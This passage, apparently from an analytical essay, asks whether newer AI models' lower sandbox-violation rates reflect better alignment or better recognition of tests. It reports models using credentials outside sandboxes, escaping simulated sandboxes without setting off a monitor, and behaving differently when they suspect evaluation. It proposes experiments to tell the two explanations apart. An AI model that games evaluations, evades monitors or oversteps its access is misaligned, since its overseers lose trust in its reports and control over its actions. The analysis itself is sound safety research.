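Approval by testing also assumes that a system behaves in the test as it will in use. Regulators have wrongly assumed this before. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may detect signs of a test without anyone intending it to.

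Suspicion can distort the results in either direction. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack because it thinks nobody will get hurt, which makes it look worse than it would be in use. Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% is hard to interpret. A model that believes somebody is checking whether it behaves well may hold back, which makes it look better. Mythos 5 wrote about the possibility of such a check in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, wrote about it much more often.

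After the July incident, Britain's data protection regulator sought information from organisations including AISI, which has committed to running such tests offline until it has stronger controls, according to Bot Mutiny. This protects outsiders, but an agent is probably more likely to recognise a test on a simulated internet than on the real one, so offline tests may be less informative.

### Better behaviour or better recognition?

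The newest results are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to restrict what an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

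Perhaps the newer models behave better. For most of them, the stated reason for not attacking in AISI's scenarios was that an attack was out of scope or harmful. In Anthropic's replays of the July run, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed.

The newer Anthropic models may instead be better at recognising tests. After reading transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues thought Opus 5.5's good record in the replays might come partly from its suspicion that somebody was testing its alignment. They could not confidently attribute the newer models' improvement to better alignment. Both explanations could be partly true.

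A simple formula shows how much depends on the share of scenarios in which suspicion affects what the model does:

*r* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Here *r* is the overall rate of violations, *s* is the share of scenarios in which suspicion affects the model's behaviour, *a* is the rate of violations in those scenarios and *b* is the rate in the rest, which is the rate that matters for real use. For Mythos 5.2, *r* is 3.1%. In the worst case, the model never breaks the rules when it suspects a test, so *a* is 0 and *b* is *r*/(1 − *s*).

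If *s* were 96%, *b* could be as high as 78%, twice the rate for Mythos 5. This limit is probably far too pessimistic, because the 96% comes from a different test and a model can consider that it might be in an evaluation without acting differently.

Another measure is much more reassuring. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an audit in which Anthropic examined the model's internal workings as well as its text. In 43% of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. With an *s* of 43%, *b* could be at most 5.4%, and Mythos 5.2 would be a large improvement on Mythos 5 even when it did not suspect a test. But the 43% comes from yet another set of tests. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changes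 the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

This matters more because newer models are also better at escaping sandboxes. In AISI's December study, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The refusals are encouraging if the model would also refuse outside a test.

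### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Anthropic could begin by reporting the sandbox results separately for scenarios with and without signs of suspicion. If violations were about equally rare in both groups, better behaviour would be the more likely explanation. But if a model voices suspicion in 96% of runs, only 40 in every 1,000 are left for comparison, and those may be unusual in other ways. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, so the absence of written suspicion may be weak evidence that the model had none.

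An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could run the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names. They could also leave the scenario unchanged and try to weaken the internal activity that accompanies recognising a test. If Mythos 5.2 stayed at around 3%, that would support the explanation that it behaves better, while a rise towards 39% would support the explanation that it is better at recognising tests. For comparison, they would need to weaken some unrelated activity to the same degree, because interfering with a model may itself make it behave worse.

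The most direct evidence would come from real work, where models seem much less likely to suspect they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its model showed awareness of being in a simulation in only 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. A company with firm permission limits could safely count how often each version of a model tries to do something those limits block. It would have to give the old and new versions similar tasks, and put the new model to work before it had the answer. Rare violations would take a long time to show up.
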